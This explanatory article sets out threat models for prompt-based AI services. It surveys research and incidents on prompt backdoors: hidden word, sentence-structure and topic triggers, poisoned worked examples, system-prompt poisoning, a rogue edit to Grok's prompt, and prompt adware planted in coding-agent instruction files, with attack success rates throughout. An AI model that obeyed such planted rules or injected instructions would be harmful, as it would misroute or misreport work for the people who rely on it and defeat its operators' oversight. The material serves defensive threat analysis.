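# The Threat Model for Prompt-as-a-Service: Who Can Tamper with a Prompt, and What Follows

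## What a prompt-based service is and who takes part in it

Prompt-as-a-service is an arrangement in which one party writes, tunes or sells prompts and another party controls the model that runs them. A prompt is input that specifies the task for a machine-learning model, usually as text but sometimes as a set of numbers or a pattern of pixels. The same general-purpose model can sort complaints with one prompt and draft contracts with another, without further training. A company that uses such a service may run part of its daily business on instructions that an outsider wrote and that, in some versions, the company cannot read.

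Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a new task, continues its training on examples of that task. This changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Prompting adapts the model without changing its weights. A language model computes the probability of each possible next word from the text so far, so putting different text before a question changes those probabilities. A model whose weights stay fixed while prompts adapt it to tasks is called a frozen model.

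Whoever writes a prompt can influence the model's judgements as well as the format of its answers. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports three experiments in which prompts changed a fixed model's judgements of how two sentences relate, the evidence it used to check a claim, and the way it linked answers to supporting passages in multi-step questions.

### How one request becomes an answer

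An imaginary firm receives 10,000 customer complaints a day and wants each one labelled as billing, delivery, safety or other. It buys a prompt for the job and runs it on a model hosted by a large AI company. The AI company is the model provider, which controls the model's weights and the servers. The seller of the prompt is the prompt supplier. The firm is the customer, and it sends requests through the provider's API, the channel by which one program calls another. The people who complain are the end users, who normally see neither the prompt nor the model. The downstream service, which receives the model's output, is routing software that forwards each complaint to a team according to its label, with safety complaints going to a person the same day.

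When a complaint comes in, the firm's software assembles a request. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, describes the usual parts. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every end user's message. OpenAI now calls the customer's part of these instructions the "developer message". The system prompt typically starts with the assistant's identity and purpose, followed by rules, examples and background material. For the complaint sorter, the rules would require exactly one of the four labels and nothing else. The examples would be a handful of old complaints with their correct labels, from which the model picks up the pattern without any change to its weights.

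The background material often varies from one request to the next. Software may search the firm's order records or its list of recalled products and paste the results into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The end user's message, here the complaint, completes the request. OpenAI compares the developer message to a function in a computer program and the user's message to the function's arguments. This fits the complaint sorter fairly well, because the instructions stay the same 10,000 times a day while the complaint changes. But unlike a conventional program, which keeps its code and data apart, a language model receives everything as one sequence of text with markers between the parts, and it prioritizes the developer's instructions only as far as its training has made it do so.

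The customer's system prompt may be one of several. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack in which the company that built the model supplies foundation instructions, the business that deploys it appends its own, and the end user's message comes last. Most parties see only what they contributed, and depending on the supply chain, there may be no one well placed to know the full set. Neumann and colleagues also gave six commercial models the same demographic information, once in the system prompt and once in the user's message. The models described people differently in the two cases and, in some tests, ranked them differently for scarce resources.

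*Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that most providers keep their own system prompts confidential, though some publish them, and that providers can revise them at short notice. A prompt that the complaint firm tested in March might therefore run under different provider instructions in April, even if the firm changed nothing. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that some providers also instruct the model to refuse when a user asks to see the system prompt. So asking the model is a poor way to find out what its instructions are.

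The model then generates its answer from the assembled text, one word or word fragment at a time. For the complaint sorter, the whole answer is one label. The API returns the label and the routing software acts on it, usually before anyone has looked at the complaint.

### Who supplies the prompt

*PromptCARE* (Yao, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used "prompt-as-a-service" in a narrower sense, for an arrangement between three parties. A prompt developer trains prompts for particular tasks and licenses them to a service provider for a share of the proceeds. The service provider keeps a pool of these prompts, matches each incoming query to the most suitable one, combines the two and sends the result to the model. Users submit queries, often vague or fragmentary, and get better answers than their own wording would have produced.

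Yao and colleagues address prompt theft, in which a service provider runs a developer's prompt without permission. Their remedy is a watermark that lets the developer recognise its prompt in use. They treat the developer as the victim, but a firm that buys a prompt has reason to ask what a dishonest developer could do to the people who rely on the prompt.

Prompts also reach customers by other commercial routes. *PRSA* (2024) distinguishes marketplaces such as PromptBase, which sell the text of the prompt, from applications that keep the prompt hidden and charge for its use. The complaint firm has bought the text of its prompt, so it can at least read it. Three further arrangements divide the work and the knowledge differently.

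In a tuning service, the customer sends its data out and gets a prompt back. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies this arrangement for image recognition. A customer without the computing power to adapt a large model sends sample pictures from the task to the supplier, which optimises a prompt. In the paper's main experiments, the prompt is a border of altered pixels, 30 pixels wide on a 224-by-224 picture. The customer places this border on every image before giving it to a publicly available model. The supplier learns a good deal about the task, because it needs the data to tune the prompt.

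A customised assistant runs on instructions that its users don't see, which protects the builder's work. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the example of OpenAI's "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that anyone could configure by describing a task in ordinary language and then share with others. OpenAI describes an assistant's name, description and conversation starters as its user-facing fields. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* confirms that the builder cannot read users' conversations, although some of what a user types may go to an outside service if the builder has connected one.

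OpenAI is now phasing that product out. It stopped the creation of new GPTs in most Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026 and set 11 December as the standard retirement date there. Plugins, which bundle instructions with connections to other applications, are replacing GPTs, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that some builders can transfer a GPT's published instructions to a plugin. Plugins can contain "skills", which are shareable files of instructions, examples and sometimes code. OpenAI scans each uploaded skill, but its *Skills in ChatGPT* still warns users to review the skill and make sure they trust its source. An outsider's instructions still run on a reputable company's model, but someone who uploads a skill can inspect the file.

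In the simplest arrangement, the customer writes its own prompt for a hosted model, without an outside prompt supplier. OpenAI's *Prompting* now encourages developers to work this way, keeping prompts in the application's code, reviewing each change like any other code change, and testing before release. OpenAI had offered to store reusable prompts on its own servers, but scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026.

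| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who writes the prompt | Who can read the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed prompt pool | Service provider | Prompt developer | Developer and service provider |
| Tuning service | Anyone, as the model is public | Outside firm | Outside firm and customer |
| Customised assistant | Model provider | Builder | Builder and model provider |
| Customer's own prompt | Model provider | Customer | Customer and model provider |
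| The complaint sorter | Model provider | Prompt supplier | Supplier, customer and model provider |

### Plain-language and learned prompts

Seeing a prompt is of little use if the reader can't understand it. A plain-language prompt is written in ordinary text. One example in OpenAI's guide, quite close to what the complaint firm needs, has the model label short product reviews as positive, negative or neutral and includes the rule "Only output a single word in your response". An employee with no technical training could check that rule against what the firm wants.

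A learned prompt is instead produced by numerical optimisation. Yao and colleagues print several for judging whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. With one of them, "tons storyline icia intrinsic", placed after the sentence, the model reached 90.2% accuracy. With another, equally opaque prompt, it reached 79.7%, and a buyer could not tell from the wording which of the two works better.

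Such strings come from a search. AutoPrompt, one of the methods that the paper describes, starts with random words and calculates which replacements would most raise the probability of the correct labels on a set of training examples. It swaps in the best candidates and repeats. In symbols, the search looks for the prompt *p* that maximises

Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *p*; *θ*)

where *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's weights, and the sum runs over the training examples. Fine-tuning pursues much the same goal by changing *θ*. Here *θ* stays fixed and only *p* moves, and nothing in the formula rewards a *p* that a human being can understand.

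Other methods use vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. A language model first converts each word of its input into a vector. Prompt Tuning inserts extra vectors at that point that correspond to no word, and P-Tuning v2 inserts them at every layer of the network. Vectors can be adjusted in tiny steps, unlike words, so they are easier to optimise and often give better results. However, the customer needs access to the model's internals to use such a prompt, which a text-only API does not provide. Huang and colleagues' border of pixels is the counterpart for images, and it needs no special access because a pixel is already a number. The complaint firm sends text to a hosted model, so it could use readable instructions or a string of odd fragments from its supplier, but not vectors.

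### Backdoors, and what a threat model states

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a trigger the attacker chose, such as a word, a visual pattern or even a topic. In the complaint sorter, a backdoor might give the label "other" to every safety complaint that mentions one brand of heater. The routing software would then keep those complaints from the person who should see them that day.

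Researchers first studied backdoors in a model's weights. An attacker can plant one by data poisoning, which means tampering with the model's training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) sorts backdoor attackers by whether they can reach the training data, the weights themselves, or only the inputs at the time of use. It also separates planting a backdoor from activating it, which is useful for prompt-based services because different people may do each. A supplier could plant the heater condition in the prompt, and an innocent customer with a faulty heater would set it off.

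Attack success rate and clean accuracy measure how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model answers correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, since a buyer will soon stop using a prompt that sorts ordinary complaints badly.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little without a comparison. In one of Huang and colleagues' ten-category image tests, a prompt with no backdoor put 9.33% of the triggered pictures into the attacker's category, about what chance would give. For a task with two labels, Zhang and colleagues take 50% as the baseline. With four equally common labels, the complaint firm should expect about 25%, so an attack success rate of 30% would hardly be evidence of a backdoor. Clean accuracy also needs to be compared with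 that of a prompt with no backdoor. In the same image test, that prompt was right only 54.99% of the time, so a backdoored prompt with a similar score would have looked normal.

A backdoor can have little effect on the overall accuracy a customer sees. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of the day's 10,000 complaints contain the trigger, the attack success rate is 95%, and clean accuracy is 92%. The model mislabels 792 of the 9,900 ordinary complaints through plain error and 95 of the triggered ones through the backdoor. If it labels the other five correctly, overall accuracy is 91.1%, against 92% for an honest prompt of the same quality. A manager who watches only the overall figure would probably attribute the difference to noise.

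A threat model specifies in advance what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and who the victim is. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a system's life at which they occur.

The entries under these headings differ a great deal between arrangements that look alike. In Huang and colleagues' paper, the malicious tuning service knows the customer's dataset and controls the whole optimisation, including the shape and position of the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the malicious builder can change only the instructions, not the underlying model. Inspecting the weights would reveal nothing wrong in either case. A defence that inspects the data would be worth considering only where someone other than the attacker holds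 that data when the tampering happens.

In a first threat model for the complaint firm, the attacker could be the prompt supplier, which wants to keep complaints about one brand of heater from reaching the safety team. The supplier knows the four labels and has perhaps seen some sample complaints. It can write anything in the prompt before the sale, but it cannot change the model, the firm's software or the complaints. The firm is a victim because it paid for a sorter and got a faulty one, but the people with the heaters, who have never heard of the supplier, stand to lose more.

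## Listing who can change what the model reads

The complaint firm's first threat model had one attacker, the prompt supplier. But the supplier's text is only part of what the model reads, and several other people can change the rest or alter the supplier's text after the sale. The firm needs a list of these people and what each could do before it decides which of them to worry about.

### How to make the list

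The easiest starting point is one real request, copied just before it leaves the firm's software. The complaint sorter's request contains the supplier's rules and examples, any recall notice or order record, and the complaint itself. The provider may later add instructions that the firm can't see. For each part, the firm traces the text back to whoever wrote it and notes everyone who could have changed it on the way.

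A prompt can pass through several systems before it reaches the model. The supplier might upload its rules to a prompt registry, a shared library from which applications fetch prompts. The firm's software would fetch the rules, a free software package would join them to the complaint, and a relay, an intermediary that forwards API requests, would pass the result to the provider. Only the supplier wrote the rules, but the registry's operator, the firm's own staff, the package's author and the relay's operator could all rewrite them.

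The list includes only people who can change the prompt, not those who can just read it. If a dozen employees can open the prompt file but only two can save a new version, the list includes those two and anyone who could steal their passwords.

Next to each name, the firm notes when that person can make a change, because a test covers only the text that existed when the test was run. If the firm tests and approves a prompt on Monday and the registry delivers a different one on Tuesday, Monday's results don't apply to the new prompt.

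How long a change lasts depends mostly on where the text is stored. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, point out that most language-model APIs are stateless by default, meaning the model doesn't remember earlier requests. A sentence in one complaint is therefore gone once the model has labelled that complaint, but the firm's software resends any sentence in the system prompt with each request.

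This makes a large difference to the number of people affected. In the invented heater example, the backdoor misfiled 95 safety complaints a day, which would add up to 2,850 if nobody noticed for 30 days. An end user who tricks the sorter with a cleverly worded complaint changes only one label. The firm's engineers could unintentionally widen the end user's reach if they save money by sending 50 complaints in one request, because a sentence in one complaint could then affect the other 49.

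The firm also needs to know who could notice a change. That person has to see the text and know the correct version. The safety team sees only the complaints that the sorter sends it, so it is unlikely to notice that others are missing.

The table below covers the case where the firm fetches its prompt from a registry, uses a relay, and sends each complaint in a separate request.

| Who | What they can write | When | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Who could notice |
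| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt supplier | Rules and examples in the system prompt | Before the sale and with each update | Until the firm replaces the prompt | Up to all 10,000 complainants a day | Staff who read or test the prompt |
| Registry | The stored copy of the prompt | Before any fetch | Until the firm fetches or restores a clean copy | Every firm that fetches that copy, and its end users | Staff who compare the copy with an approved one |
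| Relay | The whole request | On every request | One request, but the relay can repeat the change | Any complainants it chooses | Staff who send the same complaint by another route and compare labels |
| Provider's staff | The provider's own instructions, and possibly the rest | At any time | Until the provider reverses it | Potentially every customer using that model | The provider's reviewers; customers only from odd answers |
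| Customer's staff | The system prompt and the code that assembles the request | At any time | Until a colleague restores the old version | Up to all 10,000 complainants a day | Colleagues who review changes |
| End user | One complaint | On sending it | One request | Normally one person | Staff who read the complaint |
| Author of retrieved text | A recall notice or other document | Any time before the software finds it | As long as the document stays in the collection | Complainants whose cases bring up that document | Staff who check the document |

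Guo and Cai observe that earlier research focused on attacks through the user's message and on extracting secrets from the model's answers. In the complaint firm's table, the end user has the least reach of the seven.

The relay can tamper most selectively because it handles each request separately. It could alter only the complaints about one heater and leave every stored copy of the prompt intact. It could also change the label the model returns. A list of what the model reads wouldn't include that change, or a change to the model's weights by one of the provider's employees.

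A company can also insert text as a matter of policy. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending prompts to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The company used the prompts to request local data and the agents' operating instructions, as a measure against abuse. It says it will stop. The firm should therefore ask what its provider routinely adds to a request, as well as what a rogue employee might add.

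### Attackers who work together

A table with one party per row can obscure the possibility that two parties are cooperating. In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by considering three combinations of builder and user in OpenAI's customised GPTs. A dishonest builder may attack an honest user. A dishonest user may attack an honest builder, for example by extracting the assistant's secret instructions, or may use the assistant to attack other users. Both may also be dishonest, as when a builder publishes an assistant that supplies malware to people who want it.

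Their example of a dishonest builder is an assistant that helps people revise tax forms. It corrects the grammar as promised, but also alters the user's social security number and secretly sends the user's details to an outside address.

Tao and colleagues then identified five channels through which data enters or leaves an assistant: the conversation, files, the network, program commands, and logins to other services. A dishonest builder could use all five. A dishonest user could use all except the logins, and a dishonest pair needed only the conversation and files. They worked through each combination using STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized access).

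The researchers identified 26 attack vectors and validated 19 of them, fully or in part. They did not test the others, to avoid affecting the live system. In one attack, even a user who was watching had little chance of noticing, because ChatGPT displayed only the domain name of the site the assistant was contacting. A builder could direct the assistant to a malicious page on a well-known domain, and the user would see the trusted name.

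The count of 19 is evidence of what was possible on one platform, which OpenAI is now retiring, but not of how often such attacks happened. The study also covers only two possible attackers, the builder and the user, so a firm that copied its scheme would leave out the registry, the relay and the provider's staff.

The dishonest pair does carry over to the complaint sorter. A supplier could write the prompt so that any complaint containing a certain odd phrase is labeled "safety", then sell the phrase to people who want a same-day answer. Neither the prompt nor a complaint containing the phrase would look very suspicious on its own.

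### How models rank instructions

Providers train their models to give some parts of a request more weight than others. OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher-ranking one when two conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, placed the platform (OpenAI itself) above the developer and the developer above the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, places OpenAI's default guidelines below the user and, at the bottom, untrusted data, which the model ignores by default.

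OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is reorganised around five values. The order of authority seems to have stayed the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

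In the complaint sorter, the supplier's rules have the developer's rank and the complaint has the user's. If a customer adds a line ordering the model to call a late parcel a safety matter, the model should treat that line as part of the complaint and label the complaint "delivery". A recall notice ought to rank lower still, as untrusted data, but this depends on how the firm's software presents it. If the software pastes the notice into the developer message without marking where it begins and ends, the model may treat a sentence planted in the notice as one of the firm's rules.

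*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. In its announcement, Anthropic names three "principals": itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. The Decoder explains principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. The complaint firm would be an operator. Neither company's scheme has a separate category for an outside prompt supplier, whose words reach the model as the operator's or the developer's.

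OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An end user can therefore sometimes trick a model even when no one has tampered with the system prompt.

When the system prompt itself is corrupt, the model can follow the ranking perfectly and still do harm. The ranking depends on where text appears in the request, regardless of who wrote it. In the system prompt, a sentence from a dishonest supplier, a hacked registry or a disgruntled employee has the same authority as one from the firm's head of customer service. A complaint that a heater caught fire would rank below any of them.

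OpenAI's hard rules bind developers as well as users, so no supplier can legitimately switch off the rule against helping someone build a bomb. But these rules mostly prohibit seriously harmful behaviour. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required the model to obey developers and users except where an instruction fell into particular categories that required refusal or a safer answer. An instruction to file complaints about one brand under "other" looks like ordinary office procedure. A capable model might object when a complaint mentions a fire, but the firm can't count on it.

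### Experiments with a corrupt system prompt

Guo and Cai studied an attacker who can rewrite the system prompt at will. The attacker may also send a few messages at the start, but can't control what other users send later or change the model.

They describe active and passive routes to the system prompt. On the active route, the attacker breaks into a system whose prompt was benign. The attacker could exploit a flaw in the application or in a software package it depends on, or intercept traffic between the developer and the model. On the passive route, the attacker prepares a bad prompt and waits for someone to install it. The prompt might come inside an application from an app store or a service shared in an online community. A software package could also carry a backdoor that alters the developer's own prompts. The complaint firm's supplier is closest to the passive route, since the firm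 would install the prompt itself.

The paper defines poisoning mathematically. Let *sᵗ* be the original system prompt, *sᵖ* the altered one, and *f* the function that turns a system prompt and a user's message into an answer. The altered prompt is poisoned if there is some non-empty set *X* of messages for which

*f*(*sᵖ*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*sᵗ*, *x*) for every *x* in *X*.

This definition is very broad. *X* may contain a single message, so an honest correction to a prompt would also count as poisoning, because it changes some answers too. The firm can use the formula to determine whether a change matters, but it needs the rest of the threat model (who gains, who loses) to determine whether the change is an attack.

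The simplest attack in the experiments adds an explicit instruction to the system prompt, such as to lower every score by a fixed amount. Another puts wrong answers in the prompt's worked examples. The subtlest uses examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. In one example, the reasoning treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, so 9.8 is correctly judged larger than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. But the same method wrongly makes 7.18 larger than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A buyer who checked only the answers in the examples would find nothing wrong.

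Guo and Cai tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on five tasks: judging the emotion in a sentence, recognising spam, finding security flaws in code, solving logic questions, and comparing decimals. Plain orders were highly effective on every task and model. In the code task, stating in the system prompt that the program had no flaws was enough to make the model miss flaws it had previously found.

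The wrong examples, tested on GPT-4o and the larger DeepSeek-R1, worked best on decimals and had more effect when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Faulty reasoning worked well on models that answer directly, moderately on large reasoning models, and poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. The larger reasoning models could work out the correct steps and detect the conflict with the example, which weakened the attack. The smaller one was less affected because it often failed to follow the bad example at all.

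The paper rates each combination as highly, partly or not effective but gives no attack success rates, so readers can't compare the results with a baseline. The experiments also start with the bad prompt already in place, so they don't show how hard it would be to put it there. The abstract extends the findings to retrieval-augmented generation, but none of the experiments described tests it. The models are now old, but the result for plain orders is the most likely to hold today, because providers still train models to follow a developer's clear instructions. Guo and Cai similarly attribute that result to the orders being unambiguous and breaking no rule.

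They also tried to counter the faulty-reasoning attack through the user's message, using DeepSeek-V3. Asking the model to think step by step didn't help. On decimals, the attack failed only when the user's message spelled out the correct procedure in detail. On code, the model was still heavily affected even when the message hinted at which flaws to look for. People with faulty heaters don't send in a procedure for sorting complaints, and if they did, a model that ranks the developer firmly above the user should give the supplier's procedure priority.

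### A change inside the provider

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of violence against white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

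xAI gave its explanation the next day. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, the company admitted that the change had bypassed it. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. VentureBeat found the statement far from precise about the culprit and the technical details, and what happened inside the company rests largely on xAI's own word.

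Whoever changed Grok's prompt had write access to the highest-ranking instructions in the request. The change reached people across X who had no part in choosing the prompt, and instruction ranking couldn't protect them because the corrupt text ranked highest. They noticed the change because the answers had so little to do with the questions. If the same person had told Grok to slant only its answers about one company's products, users would have had much less evidence of tampering.

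xAI promised several remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review each change, IT-Online reports. It would also add checks on employees' access to the prompt and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget adds that xAI had blamed an unapproved prompt change once before, in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

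Publishing a prompt helps only if the model receives the same text. Reviewers also can't always predict how a sentence will affect the model. In July 2025, xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt after Grok began producing antisemitic material, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A data-ethics lecturer told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the toxic answers, and that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

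### A change on the customer's machine

Customers can also install the tampering themselves. In November 2026 the security company Check Point described "prompt adware" in Haiou, a free toolkit for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Haiou is a jailbreak, a tool that tries to defeat the model's safety training. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) explains that Haiou also writes an advertisement into Codex's global instruction file, which influences later responses. After that, even a greeting such as "hello" makes the agent promote a particular AI gateway, a kind of relay. Check Point thinks the toolkit is probably free because it brings customers to the paid gateway.

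This is technically a backdoor written in plain language, with a greeting as its trigger. A common trigger suits an advertiser, who wants users to see the message, but a saboteur would pick a rarer one so that testers wouldn't stumble on it.

In *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, Drimel (2026) writes for Check Point that the researchers found no sign that the gateway is malicious and did not see Haiou steal company information. Drimel worries that the same method could bias an agent's technical advice without the user's knowledge. Security teams are used to looking for suspicious programs, but this change consists of sentences in a settings file.

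Haiou appeared on GitHub on 10 July 2026. By early November, 403 people had bookmarked it and 77 had made their own copies. These figures don't measure how many people installed it. Another tool for configuring Codex includes it, so some people may have installed it without looking for a jailbreak.

Check Point's researchers also tested the injected instruction on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which identified it as a prompt injection and declined to follow it. A model may therefore refuse an instruction even when it appears in a trusted position. But a blatant advertisement is easier to recognise than a rule about which complaints to label "other", so this single refusal is weak evidence that a model would detect such a rule.

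Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes planted configuration files, which an agent loads and trusts from one session to the next, as the durable way around safety training. Sometimes the machine's owner doesn't know where the file came from. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that in October Forever Security found an instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it contained an instruction for the coding agent to install a malicious package. Forever's monitoring blocked the installation, and the researchers couldn't establish how the file had arrived. In the firm's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts.

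Coding agents read such files from the folder they start in, and according to Forever, about half of its customers start them in Downloads. The complaint sorter doesn't read these files. But if the employee who maintains its system prompt does so with a coding agent, anyone who can get a file into that employee's Downloads folder may be able to change the prompt, and the firm should add a row for them.

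## Assessing a supplier who writes plain-language instructions

The complaint firm's supplier can write instructions but can't alter the model. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker in this position could do. Their attacker builds customised assistants for other businesses, keeps the instructions secret, and lets each buyer connect the assistant to its own application. The attacker plants a backdoor by adding a rule to the instructions that tells the model to give a particular label whenever the input meets a particular condition. This can be done without training the model and takes very little skill.

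### Words, sentence structures and topics

The simplest trigger is a word. Zhang and colleagues placed a meaningless two-letter string at the start of each test input. Such a string suits a supplier with an accomplice among the end users, because somebody has to put it in the input. A supplier who wanted to hide complaints about a heater would choose the brand name instead, because the victims would type it themselves.

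A trigger can also be a sentence structure. The researchers used software to rephrase test inputs so that each one opened with a subordinate clause, as in "when we lose this game, we feel upset". The hidden rule was to look for an opening word such as "when" or "if". Such sentences look normal, so the trigger is hard to spot. Ordinary messages can also set it off by accident, since many genuine complaints begin with phrases like "When I opened the parcel".

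A topic trigger depends on what the input is about. In these experiments the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the hidden rule fixed the answer for every text on one subject, such as world news or pet supplies. The attacker doesn't have to add a word or rephrase anything, because anyone who writes about the subject triggers the rule. In the complaint sorter, a rule about heaters could apply to a complaint about "the thing that warms the bedroom" that never named a brand, and a filter that searched the message for suspicious words would find none.

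To follow a topic rule, the model has to classify the text twice, first by subject and then by the task's own labels. The researchers made this easier by having the model state the subject before giving its label. The complaint firm's prompt allows only one label as output, so its supplier couldn't ask for the extra step as openly, and topic triggers may succeed less often there than in the researchers' tests.

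### How well the attack worked

Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on six models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-3 Haiku. Their five classification datasets contained film reviews, text messages, news stories, encyclopedia entries and Amazon product reviews. The table shows some of the 2024 results, including a few of the weakest. The "Chance" and "Honest prompt" columns give the baselines for attack success rate and clean accuracy.

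| Trigger | Task and attacker's label | Model | Attack success rate | Chance | Clean accuracy | Honest prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | Text messages, "legitimate" | GPT-4 | 100% | 50% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Word | Text messages, "spam" | Claude-3 | 100% | 50% | 83.5% | 94.3% |
| Word | Amazon reviews, "toys and games" | Mixtral | 29.3% | 16.7% | 76.9% | 72.3% |
| Structure | News stories, "world" | GPT-4 | 99.3% | 25% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
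| Structure | Encyclopedia entries, "film" | LLaMA2 | 38.1% | 7.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| Topic: sport | News stories, "negative" | GPT-4 | 100% | 50% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Topic: legitimate messages | Text messages, "negative" | GPT-4 | 58.5% | 50% | 86.5% | 94.0% |

The larger commercial models were generally the easiest to subvert. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models being better at following instructions, which the attack exploits. The failures fit that explanation. GPT-4 barely beat chance when the trigger was "legitimate messages", and the researchers suggest that the models had trouble telling legitimate messages from spam. A model can't act on a topic it doesn't recognise, but GPT-4 would have no trouble recognising messages about heaters.

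The paper calls the effect on ordinary inputs negligible, which is right for most combinations, but Claude-3 lost nearly 11 percentage points of clean accuracy in the second row of the table. A buyer with no untampered prompt for comparison would probably conclude that the task was hard.

Hiding the rule in a longer prompt made little difference with the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues lengthened a 61-word prompt to 1,084 words, and the attack still succeeded on every film review containing the trigger with GPT-4 and on 99.3% with Claude-3. With LLaMA2, the success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.3%, no better than guessing. They also took the published instructions of a writing assistant from OpenAI's GPT Store and added a rule to refuse any input containing the trigger. The assistant refused 85% of those inputs, and its summaries of other texts scored almost the same as before.

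Providers have since replaced the models in these results, but the word rule still works on newer ones. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. On average, the triggered models declared vulnerable code safe 97.2% of the time and put a link to a fake website in a program's comments 94.5% of the time. When asked to write code, they introduced one type of security flaw in 86.3% of cases and another in 46.9%. With an honest prompt, the same kinds of trigger produced the attacker's output at most 7.5% of the time, so the hidden rule caused nearly all of the effect.

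### Corrupted worked examples

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that an attacker can put a backdoor in a prompt without adding a rule, by hiding a false pattern in the worked examples. Suppose a prompt for judging film reviews includes several favourable and unfavourable examples. The attacker adds a bland remark about having seen the film in 3D to some of the unfavourable ones. Every label is still correct, but the remark appears only beside the label "negative". A model that picks up this association will call a favourable review negative if it contains the same remark.

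In the complaint sorter, the examples for the label "other" might all mention one brand of heater. Each could be a harmless, correctly labelled question about colours or delivery to the Channel Islands, so an employee who checked the examples one by one would approve them all.

Zhao and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 95.0% over three datasets on OPT, a family of open models. On the 6.7-billion-parameter version, the attack made the model label 99.8% of triggered film reviews negative, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 91%. These success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who count every triggered input, including those whose correct label is already the one the attacker wants. Zhao and colleagues exclude those inputs. On a two-label task, an attack that did nothing would score about 50% by Zhang and colleagues' method, but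 only the model's ordinary error rate by Zhao and colleagues' method.

The 99.8% rate also depended on the trigger coming at the end of the text. The rate fell to 36.2% when the researchers moved the trigger to the beginning, and to 19.8% when they put it at random positions. An attacker can't control where people complaining about a heater put the brand name, so this version of the attack would probably do much worse outside the laboratory.

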